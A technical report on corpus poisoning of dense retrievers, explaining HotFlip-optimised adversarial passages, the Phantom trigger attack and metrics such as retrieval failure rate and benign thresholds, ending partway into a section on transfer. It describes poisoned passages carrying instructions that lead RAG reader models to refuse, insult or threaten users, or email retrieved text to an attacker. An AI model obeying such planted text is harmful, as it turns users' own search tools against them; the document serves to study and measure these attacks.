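# Measuring How Often Poisoned Passages Fail to Reach the Top Results of Dense Retrievers

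## Dense retrieval and poisoned passages

A dense retriever is a search model that turns a query and every passage in a collection into vectors, then returns the passages whose vectors score highest against the query's. It is often the first stage of a question-answering system, where it narrows millions of passages to a few dozen, and a second model, the reader, works out an answer from those.

Older search methods match words. BM25, the best known of them, scores a passage by the query terms it contains, with more weight on rare terms, so it can miss a passage that answers the question in different words. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. A passage about the actor who played the "villain" Sauron answers it. A dense retriever can find that passage if it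 has learned to give "bad guy" and "villain" similar vectors.

Because dense retrievers don't rely on exact wording, they can also be manipulated. An encoder assigns a vector to any string of text, even nonsense, so an attacker who can add passages to the collection can search for a string whose vector scores high against many queries. The retrieval failure rate is the percentage of targeted queries for which none of these poisoned passages reaches the top k results. It varies widely with the retriever, the collection and the kind of attack.

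### From a query to the top k

A dense retriever has a query encoder, $E_q$, and a passage encoder, $E_p$. Each is a neural network, typically a BERT model (a transformer pre-trained on general text) that outputs one vector of 768 numbers. The score of a passage $p$ for a query $q$ is the inner product of their vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=E_q(q)^{\top}E_p(p)$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Some systems instead use cosine similarity, which ignores the vectors' lengths.

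A passage's vector does not depend on the query, so a search system can compute all the passage vectors once, store them in an index, and encode only the query when it arrives. A similarity-search library such as FAISS then finds the k highest-scoring passages, where k is usually 20 to 100, according to Karpukhin and colleagues. A model that reads the query and the passage together can capture finer interactions between them, but it would have to process every document again for each new query, as Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*.

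As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose the query "how tall is the Eiffel Tower" has the vector (2, 1) and the collection holds three passages.

| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, on the tower's height | (1.5, 1.0) | 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.0 = 4.0 |
| B, on the tower's builder | (1.0, 1.2) | 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 1.2 = 3.2 |
| C, on bakeries in Paris | (0.2, 1.4) | 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.4 = 1.8 |

With k = 2, the retriever returns passages A and B. It returns B even though B does not answer the question, because the search has no minimum score and always returns the k highest-scoring passages. A new passage must score above 3.2 to displace B.

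### The test collections

Two collections, MS MARCO and Natural Questions (NQ), appear in nearly every experiment on poisoned passages and are also used to train the retrievers under test. MS MARCO (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) has 8,841,823 passages from 3.6 million web documents and about a million questions that people typed into Bing. NQ (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia pages. For each query, an annotator looked at one page from the top five search results and marked the paragraph and short phrase that answered it, if the page had any.

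The relevance labels in MS MARCO are incomplete. Editors saw about ten passages retrieved by Bing for each question and marked the ones they used to write their answer. Bajaj and colleagues warn that other passages in the collection probably answer some of the questions too. The missing labels complicate measurements of ordinary search accuracy, but they matter much less for counting poisoned passages in the results, because the experimenter knows which passages are poisoned.

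*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that packages 18 such collections, drawn from nine retrieval tasks, in one format. It tests retrievers "zero-shot", meaning on collections they were not trained on. The paper also reports results on MS MARCO but leaves them out of the zero-shot comparison, because most of the models it evaluates had trained on that collection. FiQA consists of financial questions, and in ArguAna each query is a whole argument. The sizes below are for the BEIR versions.

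| Collection | Passages | Test queries | Words per query | Words per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 6,980 | 6.0 | 56.0 |
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 3,452 | 9.2 | 78.9 |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 648 | 10.8 | 132.3 |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 1,406 | 193.0 | 166.8 |

Two experiments on NQ may search different sets of passages. Karpukhin and colleagues answered NQ questions from a December 2018 Wikipedia dump, which they split into 21,015,324 blocks of 100 words. A poisoned passage in that index competes with nearly eight times as many passages as it would in the BEIR version of NQ.

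### How the retrievers learned

Five retrievers recur in the poisoning experiments: Contriever, Contriever-MS, two versions of DPR, and ANCE. All of them come out of contrastive training. Each training step takes a query $q$, one passage $p^{+}$ that belongs with it and several passages $p^{-}_{1},\dots,p^{-}_{n}$ that do not, and adjusts the encoders to lower a loss. In the form that Karpukhin and colleagues use, the loss is

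$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^{+})}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^{+})}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\mathrm{sim}(q,p^{-}_{j})}}$$

The training loss falls as the right passage's score rises relative to the scores of the wrong ones. Much of the difference between the retrievers is in where these passages come from.

Izacard and colleagues trained Contriever without labelled queries. They took stretches of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), half from Wikipedia and half from CCNet, a collection of filtered web pages. From each stretch they cut two random spans, using one as the query and the other as its passage. Each span covered between 5% and 50% of the stretch, and they deleted each token with a probability of 10%. The wrong passages were spans from other documents, kept in a queue of 131,072 vectors from earlier batches. The loss divides every score by 0.05, which magnifies the differences between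 scores. A single encoder handles both queries and passages, and its output is the average of the vectors in its last layer. Because the two spans can overlap, the training rewards exact word matches, as BM25 does, along with matches of meaning.

Contriever-MS, which some papers write as Contriever-ms or Contriever-MSMARCO, is Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO. This report calls the benchmark corpus a model was fine-tuned on its home corpus, so MS MARCO is the home corpus of Contriever-MS. The fine-tuning pairs each match a real query with a passage that editors marked as relevant. Izacard and colleagues first trained a model for 20,000 steps against randomly chosen wrong passages. They used that model to find hard negatives, which are wrong passages that it ranks high, and then trained a second model with some of these mixed in.

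The fine-tuning raised recall at 100, the share of a query's relevant passages that appear in the first 100 results, from 67.2% to 89.1% on MS MARCO and from 77.1% to 92.5% on NQ, which was not used in the fine-tuning. This large improvement in ordinary search is not in itself evidence of resistance to poisoning, because a retriever can improve this much at finding relevant passages without getting any better at excluding passages designed to reach the top results.

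DPR, the Dense Passage Retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, uses separate BERT networks for questions and passages and is trained on labelled questions. The negative passages for each question are the correct passages for the other questions in its batch of 128, plus one passage that BM25 ranks high but that lacks the answer. The team trained DPR-nq on the 58,880 NQ questions whose answer passage they could match to their Wikipedia index. They trained DPR-mul on about 123,000 questions from NQ, TriviaQA, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC, and left out SQuAD because its questions come from only some 500 Wikipedia articles.

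DPR performs worse on MS MARCO, which it was not trained on. Izacard and colleagues report that its recall at 100 is 88.0% on NQ but only 55.2% on MS MARCO, which is lower than Contriever's without any fine-tuning.

*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduces ANCE, which uses the model being trained to find hard negatives across the whole corpus. Thakur and colleagues tested the public version, which was trained on MS MARCO.

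These retrievers differ in several respects. DPR and Contriever-MS, for instance, differ in the number of encoders, how they extract a vector from the network, and the questions used in training, so a gap between them under attack cannot be attributed to any one of these differences. Contriever and Contriever-MS are the closest to a controlled comparison because they share an architecture and kind of pre-training, and differ mainly in Contriever-MS's fine-tuning on MS MARCO.

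### Poisoning the corpus

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) describe an attack they named "corpus poisoning", in which a malicious user inserts a few crafted passages into a collection so that the retriever returns them among its top results. In the toy collection above, a poisoned passage with the vector (1.6, 0.5) would score 3.7 and take B's place, while one with the vector (1.2, 0.5) would score 2.9 and stay out of the top results. Zhong and colleagues inserted at most 500 passages into NQ's 2.7 million, less than 0.02% of the collection. They consider the attack realistic for platforms that anyone can write to, such as Wikipedia and Reddit.

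Corpus poisoning differs from data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the examples used to train a model. Data poisoning changes the model's weights, so the damage persists wherever the model is used. Corpus poisoning leaves the weights unchanged, and deleting the poisoned passage ends the attack. The same passage may succeed or fail depending on which retriever indexes the collection, which is why it makes sense to compare retrievers. Both attacks can lead to a user seeing the same bad passage, but a defence against one does not necessarily help against the other. For example, cleaning the training set does not stop a passage that is added after training.

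Attacks on the corpus differ in which queries they target. A single-query attack targets one query that the attacker knows in advance. Much of the earlier work that Zhong and colleagues cite is of this kind or close to it, and makes small edits to an existing passage to change its rank for one query or a small set. A trigger attack targets every query that contains a chosen word or name, such as a company's name. The user types this trigger, whereas the "universal adversarial triggers" in the literature on text classifiers are phrases that the attacker puts in front of the input. A universal attack targets as many queries as possible, including queries the attacker has never seen.

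Zhong and colleagues studied the universal kind. They optimised their passages on a collection's training queries and counted successes on its held-out test queries. To make several passages, they clustered the training queries by vector similarity and made one passage per cluster.

The attacker's access to the retriever matters as much as the target. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target retriever's weights and can compute gradients, which show how changing the text would affect the score. Experimenters can easily get the weights of Contriever, DPR and ANCE from public repositories, but an attacker facing a company's private retriever cannot get its weights so easily. That attacker usually relies on a transfer attack instead, building the passage with a retriever whose weights are available and then trying it on the private one.

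Poisoned passages made for one retriever have so far rarely worked against another. When Zhong and colleagues moved passages between similar retrievers, such as from Contriever to Contriever-MS, fewer than 0.5% of queries returned one, and between different families of retriever none did. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) repeated the test with seven retrievers in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* and got success rates of 0.0% for most pairings. Withstanding a transfer attack of this type is therefore very weak evidence that a retriever resists poisoning.

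In papers, "transfer" can also mean moving the passages to another collection while keeping the same retriever. Zhong and colleagues optimised 50 passages for Contriever on NQ queries and inserted them into the FiQA collection, where at least one reached the top 20 for 94.1% of the queries. The attacker still has the retriever's weights in that experiment, so the attack is white-box with respect to the retriever.

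Assuming that the attacker knows the queries is separate from assuming access to the weights. In one experiment, Li and colleagues drop the assumption about queries and instead optimise the poisoned passages against a sample of passages from the collection.

### The HotFlip objective

These universal attacks adapt HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) devised to make text classifiers err. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker has to swap whole tokens and can't make tiny changes as with an image's pixels. Testing every possible swap would require a separate run of the model for each. HotFlip instead uses the gradient to estimate the effects of all the swaps from a single forward and backward pass, then picks out the promising ones.

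Ebrahimi and colleagues chose the swaps that most increased a classifier's loss. Zhong and colleagues start from an ordinary passage and replace its tokens one at a time, guided by the gradient, so as to raise the passage's average similarity to a set of queries $Q$. The passage they look for is

$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E_q(q)^{\top}E_p(a')$$

where $a'$ ranges over sequences of tokens. Since the inner product is linear, this average equals the inner product of $E_p(a')$ with the mean of the query vectors, so the search is in effect for a text that scores high against one averaged query. The ordinary passages of the collection appear nowhere in the formula. Raising the average does not guarantee a place in the top k for any particular query, because that also depends on the scores of the passages already there.

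## What counts as a retrieval failure

An attacker optimises an average score over many queries, but retrieval succeeds or fails on each query separately, depending on whether a poisoned passage reaches the top k results. Zhong and colleagues report the attack success rate at k (ASR@k), the percentage of test queries for which at least one poisoned passage is in the top k. *Phantom* (Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues, 2024) reports the retrieval failure rate (Ret-FR), the share of queries for which no poisoned passage is in the top k. A lower Ret-FR means a more successful attack.

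Phantom is a trigger attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which pairs a retriever with a language model as its reader. The attacker adds a single passage to the collection, built for one trigger such as "xbox" or "lebron james". The passage begins with a string of tokens, optimised with HotFlip, that gets it into the results, and ends with a plain-language instruction to the reader. If the reader would ignore the instruction, the attacker inserts another string just before it, optimised using the reader's gradients. Depending on the experiment, the instruction is to refuse to answer, to give a hostile opinion of the trigger, to insult or threaten the user, to repeat the retrieved passages, or to email them to the attacker.

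In the main experiments, Contriever searches MS MARCO with k = 5. For each trigger, Chaudhari and colleagues test 25 real queries that contain it, repeat the experiment three times with different random seeds, and average the results. The figures below come from the paper's 2024 version.

### The two rates as averages

Let $Q$ be the set of test queries, $A$ the set of poisoned passages, and $T_k(q)$ the k passages that the retriever returns for the query $q$ once $A$ is in the collection. Define an indicator that is 1 when the attack gets through and 0 when it does not:

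$$h_k(q)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } T_k(q)\cap A\neq\varnothing\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Both rates are averages of this indicator over the queries:

$$\mathrm{ASR@}k=\frac{100\%}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}h_k(q)\qquad\qquad \mathrm{Ret\text{-}FR}=\frac{100\%}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\bigl(1-h_k(q)\bigr)$$

The two rates add up to 100% provided that both are measured with the same $Q$, $A$, k, retriever and other passages in the collection. Phantom has only one passage in $A$. For an attack with several, a query counts towards Ret-FR only if all of them miss the top k.

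A retrieval success rate can be safely converted to a retrieval failure rate (Ret-FR) within a single experiment. Zhong and colleagues inserted one poisoned passage into MS MARCO, and Contriever returned it in the top 20 for 75.2% of the test queries, which is a Ret-FR of 24.8%. Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked Contriever on MS MARCO with one passage, and they report a Ret-FR of 9.3% for the trigger "amazon". The 15-point difference can't be attributed to the method alone, because Chaudhari and colleagues used only queries that mention Amazon, while the queries in the other experiment can be about anything. Their passage also had to reach the top 5, which is harder than reaching the top 20.

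A Ret-FR is hard to interpret without its k. For fixed passages and queries, a longer list of results can only add successes, so the rate falls or stays level as k grows. For the trigger "xbox", Chaudhari and colleagues report 16.0% at k = 3, 10.7% at k = 5 and 6.7% at k = 10.

Averages of so few yes-or-no outcomes are also coarse. With 25 queries and three runs, each figure is an average of 75 outcomes and changes in steps of 1.3 percentage points, so 9.3% is seven misses and 4.0% is three. When Chaudhari and colleagues raised the number of test queries from 25 to 75 per run, Ret-FR fell from 9.3% to 6.7% for "iphone" and rose from 2.7% to 5.6% for "netflix", which narrowed the gap between the two triggers from 6.6 points to 1.1.

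### Whose failure it is

In ordinary search evaluation, a retrieval failure is a query for which the retriever missed the relevant passage. In "retrieval failure rate", the failure is the attacker's, because the poisoned passage did not reach the top results. The name is misleading because it suggests a defect in the search engine, when a higher rate means a weaker attack. The appendix to *Phantom* adds to the confusion by sometimes calling the same quantity "retriever failure rate". Zhong and colleagues use "fail" in the opposite sense. When they write that dense retrievers "fail on a large number of queries", they mean that the retrievers returned poisoned passages.

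The two kinds of failure can occur together or apart.

| | A relevant passage is in the top k | No relevant passage is in the top k |
|---|---|---|
| **A poisoned passage is in the top k** | Search works, attack works | Search fails, attack works |
| **No poisoned passage is in the top k** | Search works, attack fails | Search fails, attack fails |

Ret-FR is the share of queries in the bottom row, including those for which the retriever also found no useful passages. A retriever that returned five random passages from the 8.8 million in MS MARCO would almost never return a given poisoned passage, so its Ret-FR would be very close to 100% even though it would be useless for search. A high Ret-FR is only desirable in a retriever that also finds relevant passages, which has to be measured separately on the same collection.

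### Counts, precision and rank

When an attacker inserts several passages, it matters how many of them get in, and Ret-FR does not record that. Suppose an experimenter tests ten queries with k = 5 against a collection that holds five poisoned passages, with these results:

| Queries | Poisoned passages in the top 5 of each | Places taken in total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |

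The retriever returns one of the five poisoned passages for six of the ten queries, all five for two queries, and none for the other two. At least one poisoned passage therefore appears for eight queries, so ASR@5 is 80% and Ret-FR is 20%. The average count is 1.6 poisoned passages per query. Precision here is the share of returned passages that are poisoned, which is 16 of 50, or 32%. Recall is the share of a query's poisoned passages that the retriever returns, and it also averages 32%. Precision and recall are equal because each query has as many poisoned passages as places in its list. F1, their harmonic mean, is therefore also 32%.

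These terms come from ordinary search evaluation, where high precision is good. Here the "correct" results are the attacker's poisoned passages, so a high value is bad for the user.

The 32% precision in this example does not determine the Ret-FR. If poisoned passages filled all five places on three queries and one place on a fourth, they would still hold 16 of the 50 places, but the other six queries would be free of them and Ret-FR would be 60%. If the 16 places were spread over all ten queries, Ret-FR would be 0%.

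For an attack with a single passage, recall equals ASR@k and precision equals ASR@k divided by k. A Phantom passage retrieved for every query therefore has a precision of 20% at k = 5, which is the maximum. Comparing that 20% with the precision of an attack that inserts five passages would make Phantom look misleadingly weak. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that adds several passages for each query the attacker has chosen. For such an attack, the number of poisoned passages retrieved is more informative than whether any were retrieved, because if all five retrieved passages are poisoned, the reader has no clean text to compare them with.

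The success rate per passage is another quantity that looks similar. Zhong and colleagues note that the earlier work on edited passages reported the share of those passages that succeeded. In the ten-query example, all five passages reached the top 5 at least twice, so the success rate per passage would be 100% by that criterion, compared with 80% per query. A universal attack can also show the opposite pattern, with one passage responsible for nearly all the successes while the others never appear.

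Ret-FR is also the same whether the poisoned passage ranks first or fifth. Rank matters to a person who reads only the first result, and it indicates whether the attack would still work if the system's owner shortened the list. Comparing Ret-FR at several values of k recovers some of this information. If the three "xbox" figures above come from the same passages and queries, the poisoned passage was among the first three results for 84.0% of queries, fourth or fifth for 5.3%, sixth to tenth for 4.0%, and lower for the remaining 6.7%. Cutting the list from ten passages to three would therefore have removed only about a tenth of the successes.

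### Damage to ordinary search

A poisoned passage can enter the top k without making the search results worse, because the passage it displaces may be irrelevant. A drop in search quality is therefore an unreliable measure of whether the attack succeeded. In the toy Eiffel Tower collection, the poisoned passage scores 3.7 and displaces the passage on the tower's builder, which did not answer the question. The attack succeeds, but the share of relevant passages in the top 2 does not change.

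Zhong and colleagues optimised 50 passages to score high under BM25, the word-matching method, and inserted them into NQ. Retrieval performance did not change at all, which they equate with an attack success rate of 0%. They may well be right, since poisoned passages that often entered the results would probably have displaced a relevant passage at some point. But a direct count of poisoned passages in the results would avoid the need for that assumption.

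### The trigger attack's missing rate

Phantom's passage is supposed to come up "if and only if" the query contains the trigger. Ret-FR measures only whether the passage comes up when the trigger is present. A passage that the retriever returned for every query would therefore have a Ret-FR of 0%, the best possible score, even though it would also come up for every query without the trigger.

A trigger attack therefore needs a second rate. If $Q_{\mathrm{out}}$ is a set of queries without the trigger, the rate is

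$$\mathrm{Untriggered\ rate}=\frac{100\%}{|Q_{\mathrm{out}}|}\sum_{q\in Q_{\mathrm{out}}}h_k(q)$$

and the attacker wants it near zero. Chaudhari and colleagues report no such figure. Their test queries all contain the trigger, and the "no-attack" results in their tables show what the reader does with those same queries when the poisoned passage is absent. Their evidence on queries without the trigger is an example from ChatRTX, an NVIDIA application that answers questions from the files on a user's computer. They loaded it with about 50,000 emails from the Enron collection and inserted a passage with the trigger "credit". The application did not return the passage for a question about finance tips, and did return it for a similar question that contained the word. One pair of questions shows that the behaviour is possible and gives no idea of how often it holds.

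The design of the attack gives some reason to expect selectivity. Chaudhari and colleagues take $n$ queries without the trigger, append the trigger $t$ to each, and look for a passage $p$ that minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl[\mathrm{sim}(q_i,p)-\mathrm{sim}(q_i\oplus t,\,p)\Bigr]$$

where $q_i\oplus t$ is the query with the trigger added. The loss falls as the passage scores higher on the triggered versions than on the originals. With the inner product as the score, it can be rewritten as

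$$L=-\,E_p(p)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[E_q(q_i\oplus t)-E_q(q_i)\bigr]$$

The sum is the average shift that the trigger causes in a query's vector, and the attacker wants a passage whose vector has a large component in the direction of that shift.

This objective rewards a gap between two scores, though, and a place in the top k depends on the scores themselves. Suppose the results for some query have a cut-off of 1.0. A passage that scores 1.5 with the trigger and 0.5 without it is selective. A passage that scores 3.5 with and 2.5 without has the same loss and comes up both times. Nothing in the formula prefers the first. In their discussion of which triggers can work at all, Chaudhari and colleagues state the stricter condition: there must be a vector $v$ such that

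$$E_q(q)^{\top}v>s_k(q)\ \text{ for every } q \text{ with the trigger},\qquad E_q(q)^{\top}v<s_k(q)\ \text{ for every } q \text{ without it}$$

where $s_k(q)$ is the score of the lowest-ranked passage that the retriever returns for $q$. Some words change a query's vector too little for any $v$ to satisfy both halves. Ret-FR estimates how often the first half fails for the passage that the attacker actually built, and the untriggered rate would do the same for the second.

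The omission matters most for Contriever, the retriever in most of the Phantom experiments. Zhong and colleagues got one passage into its top 20 for three quarters of MS MARCO test queries without choosing a trigger. If queries that mention Amazon behave like the rest, that passage would have a Ret-FR of about 25% on them at k = 20, even though it doesn't target them. A low Ret-FR on Contriever is therefore weak evidence that the trigger causes the retrieval. The same result on DPR would be stronger evidence, because a single universal passage reached DPR's top 20 for at most 0.1% of queries.

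When the trigger is rare, even a small untriggered rate can make most of a passage's appearances unintended. Suppose a passage has a Ret-FR of 4% and also appears for 1% of queries without the trigger, and that one query in a thousand contains the trigger. Out of a million queries, the passage appears for 960 of the 1,000 with the trigger and 9,990 of the 999,000 without it. More than nine in ten of its appearances are unintended, and each gives somebody a chance to notice it.

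The result would depend on the choice of untriggered queries. Most random MS MARCO queries are about subjects far from video games, so an "xbox" passage could easily stay out of their results. Questions about other consoles would be a harder test. A fair measurement would include both kinds of query and report them separately.

### From retrieval to the reader's answer

The attacker wants the poisoned passage retrieved so that the reader model will produce a certain output. End-to-end success is the percentage of queries on which the model produces that output. What counts as success depends on the attacker's instruction. A refusal or a declaration of hatred is easy to recognise, but Chaudhari and colleagues had to judge insults and threats by hand. When the instruction was to repeat passages, they measured how closely the output matched the retrieved text, which doesn't give a success rate.

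For the yes-or-no objectives, let $F$ be Ret-FR as a fraction. Let $a$ be the share of successes among queries for which the retriever returned the poisoned passage, and $b$ the share among the remaining queries. End-to-end success is then

$$S=(1-F)\,a+F\,b$$

If the reader never gives the output without the poisoned passage, $b$ is zero and $S$ cannot exceed $1-F$. People have this limit in mind when they treat retrieval as the first step the attack must complete.

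With the trigger "lebron james", Contriever as the retriever and Llama3-8B as the reader, Ret-FR is 4.0% and the hostile opinion appears on 96.0% of queries, which add up to exactly 100%. The reader never gave that opinion without the attack, so it must have followed the instruction every time it received the poisoned passage. This inference holds only if the 96.0% is a share of all queries. The caption to the main results mentions scenarios where the poisoned document "is retrieved", which could suggest a share of successful retrievals only. However, a second table in the appendix reports the same result as 24 out of 25 queries, which confirms that the 96.0% is a share of all queries.

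Other results exceed the supposed ceiling. For "iphone", with Gemma-2B as the reader and refusal as the objective, Ret-FR is 9.3%, which should cap success at 90.7%, yet the reported success is 93.3%. The retriever returned the poisoned passage in 68 of the 75 outcomes and the reader refused in 70, so at least two refusals happened without the passage. This is possible because Gemma-2B refused 52.0% of the "iphone" queries even without an attack, so $b$ is well above zero. Success also exceeds the ceiling with Vicuna-7B as the reader for "olympics" on NQ (93.3% success at a Ret-FR of 16.7%) and for "disney" on HotpotQA, another question-answering collection (94.7% at 8.0%). The objective is refusal in all of these cases, and the hostile-opinion results never exceed the ceiling.

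A refusal rate under attack is therefore hard to interpret without the refusal rate before the attack. The trigger "spotify" makes a good comparison because Contriever returned the poisoned passage for every query, so any difference between the rows below comes from the reader model.

| Reader | Refusals without the attack | Refusals with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 16.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 50.7% | 92.0% |
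| Llama3-8B | 18.6% | 81.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 57.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not reported | 53.3% |
| GPT-4 | not reported | 25.3% |

Perfect retrieval raised the refusal rate by only nine points with Gemma-7B but by 84 with Vicuna-7B. GPT-4 answered about three quarters of the queries even with the poisoned passage in its context, and it isn't clear how many of its refusals the attack caused. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, so the percentages don't show how current readers would behave, but a Ret-FR of 0.0% is still compatible with almost any end-to-end result.

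Low end-to-end success is poor evidence that a retriever kept the passage out, because the reader may have resisted the passage after it was retrieved. For the trigger "bmw", Ret-FR is 2.7%, yet Vicuna-7B produced no insults until a string aimed at the reader was added to the passage, after which it produced them for 52.0% of queries. For "lebron james", the same kind of addition raised the rate of hostile opinions from Vicuna-7B from 17.3% to 81.3%.

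The two stages also partly overlap in how the passage is built. Chaudhari and colleagues first optimise the retrieval string together with the instruction, then create the string aimed at the reader and insert it between them. The insertion changes the passage's vector, so it could raise or lower Ret-FR. They report a single Ret-FR for the versions with and without the string, so the size of this effect is unknown. Measuring Ret-FR for the finished attack requires testing the passage with the string inserted.

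Changing k affects the two stages differently. With Gemma-2B and a hostile opinion of "lebron james", increasing k from five passages to ten lowered Ret-FR from 4.0% to 2.7%, but end-to-end success also fell, from 90.7% to 73.3%. The reader may be less likely to follow a poisoned passage when it appears with nine ordinary ones. That can't fully explain the drop, because success was also lower at k = 3 (78.7%). Part of the difference could be noise, since the spread between runs was about two queries in 25.

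## The score a poisoned passage has to beat

A poisoned passage reaches the top k if it outscores the k-th best ordinary passage for the query. That passage's score is the query's benign threshold, $s_k(q)$. An experimenter can find it by searching the collection before adding any poisoned text. In the Eiffel Tower example with k = 2, the benign threshold is 3.2, the score of the passage on the tower's builder.

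The margin is the best poisoned score minus the benign threshold:

$$m_k(q)=\max_{a\in A}E_q(q)^{\top}E_p(a)-s_k(q)$$

If the margin is positive, fewer than k ordinary passages score as high as the best poisoned passage, so it has a place in the results. If the margin is negative, at least k ordinary passages score higher and take all the places. Counting a tie as a failure, the retrieval failure rate is the share of queries with a margin at or below zero:

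$$\mathrm{Ret\text{-}FR}=\frac{100\%}{|Q|}\,\bigl|\{q\in Q: m_k(q)\le 0\}\bigr|$$

Only the highest-scoring poisoned passage matters here, because the others rank below it and can't push it out of the top results. Once the experimenter has stored the benign thresholds, testing a new poisoned passage takes one score per query and no new search.

The margin also shows how narrowly a passage succeeds or fails, which Ret-FR does not. A passage that misses by 0.01 and one that misses by 1.0 both count as failures, but a small change to the collection could turn the near miss into a success. Margins from different retrievers aren't directly comparable, since their scores can be on different scales.

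The HotFlip objective described earlier does not include the ordinary passages, but maximising it also maximises the average margin, because the benign thresholds stay the same whatever text the attacker tries. A passage with a high average margin can still have a high failure rate. Suppose one passage has margins of 2.0, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 on four queries, and another has a margin of 0.1 on all four. The first passage scores higher on the objective because its average margin is 0.425, but it fails on three queries, while the second fails on none.

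### The effect of k

Suppose a query's ten best ordinary passages score 1.92, 1.84, 1.77, 1.69, 1.61, 1.56, 1.52, 1.47, 1.43 and 1.38, and a poisoned passage scores 1.50. With k = 5, the benign threshold is 1.61, the margin is −0.11, and the attack fails. With k = 10, the threshold drops to 1.38, the margin is +0.12, and the attack succeeds. The poisoned passage ranks eighth in both cases, so the attack succeeds whenever k is at least 8.

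How much Ret-FR changes with k therefore depends on how many queries have a poisoned passage just below the cut-off. Chaudhari and colleagues report these rates for their trigger attack on Contriever:

| Trigger | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "xbox" | 16.0% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| "lebron james" | 5.3% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| "amazon" | 9.3% | 9.3% | 8.0% |

For "xbox", misses fall from 12 of the 75 outcomes at k = 3 to five at k = 10, but for "amazon" they fall only from seven to six. The "amazon" passage is retrieved for most queries, but when it isn't, it usually ranks far down, so a moderately longer list would hardly help the attacker.

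*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) gives a steadier estimate because its test is larger. It describes a white-box attack on Contriever that adds one fluent poisoned passage for each known query. On 3,452 NQ queries, the failure rate was 23.2% at k = 5 and 15.4% at k = 10, so about a third of the passages that missed the top five ranked sixth to tenth.

### Why the size of the collection predicts little

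Adding ordinary passages to a collection can raise a query's benign threshold but never lower it. Ret-FR therefore cannot fall as the collection grows, provided the queries and poisoned passages stay the same.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that the scores of the ordinary passages for a query are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In a collection of $N$ passages, the benign threshold is then roughly

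$$s_k\approx\mu+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share of the distribution into a number of standard deviations from the mean. With k = 20, the threshold is about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean in ArguAna's 8,674 passages and about 4.6 in MS MARCO's 8.8 million. A thousandfold increase in size thus makes the attacker's task harder by less than two standard deviations. Changing k has a smaller effect still: on MS MARCO, going from k = 3 to k = 10 lowers the threshold by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

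Zhong and colleagues found almost the opposite of the pattern we would expect if the mean and the spread were the same in every collection, with poisoned passages succeeding most often in the smallest ones. They optimised 50 passages for Contriever on the training queries of NQ and another 50 on those of MS MARCO, then inserted each set into other BEIR collections. The table also includes results on the source collections.

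| Collection | Passages | 20th best in the model (standard deviations above the mean) | ASR@20, passages from NQ | ASR@20, passages from MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 2.8 | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| SCIDOCS | 25,657 | 3.2 | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 3.4 | 94.1% | 96.8% |
| TREC-COVID | 171,332 | 3.7 | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| Quora | 522,391 | 4.0 | 97.2% | 98.3% |
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 4.3 | 99.4% | 98.7% |
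| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 4.5 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| FEVER | 5,416,568 | 4.5 | 97.9% | 86.4% |
| MS MARCO | 8,841,823 | 4.6 | 95.3% | 98.6% |

The passages from NQ failed on 30.4% of queries in ArguAna and on none in HotpotQA, which is about 600 times larger. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. TREC-COVID, for instance, has only 50 queries, so each one accounts for two percentage points.

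The model is inaccurate because its mean and spread vary between collections, and even between queries in the same collection. Its bell curve also fits the best-scoring passages poorly, since training causes the encoders to give relevant passages unusually high scores. The benign threshold can be higher for a query with thirty closely related passages in a small collection than for a query with no good match among millions.

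The poisoned passage's own score changes too. Zhong and colleagues optimised their passages on short questions, whereas ArguAna's queries are whole arguments and SCIDOCS involves predicting citations between scientific papers. The poisoned passages may score lower against such queries, or the ordinary passages may score higher. A reader can't distinguish these explanations using the published success rates, but could with the benign thresholds and the poisoned passages' scores.

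### Do the passages only work on familiar queries?

The transfer rates may be high because the test queries resemble the NQ training queries. Zhong and colleagues tested this by inserting only one of the 50 poisoned passages for each test query. In one version, they found the most similar NQ training query and inserted the passage that scored highest against it. In the other, they assigned the test query to one of the 50 clusters of training queries and inserted the passage made for that cluster.

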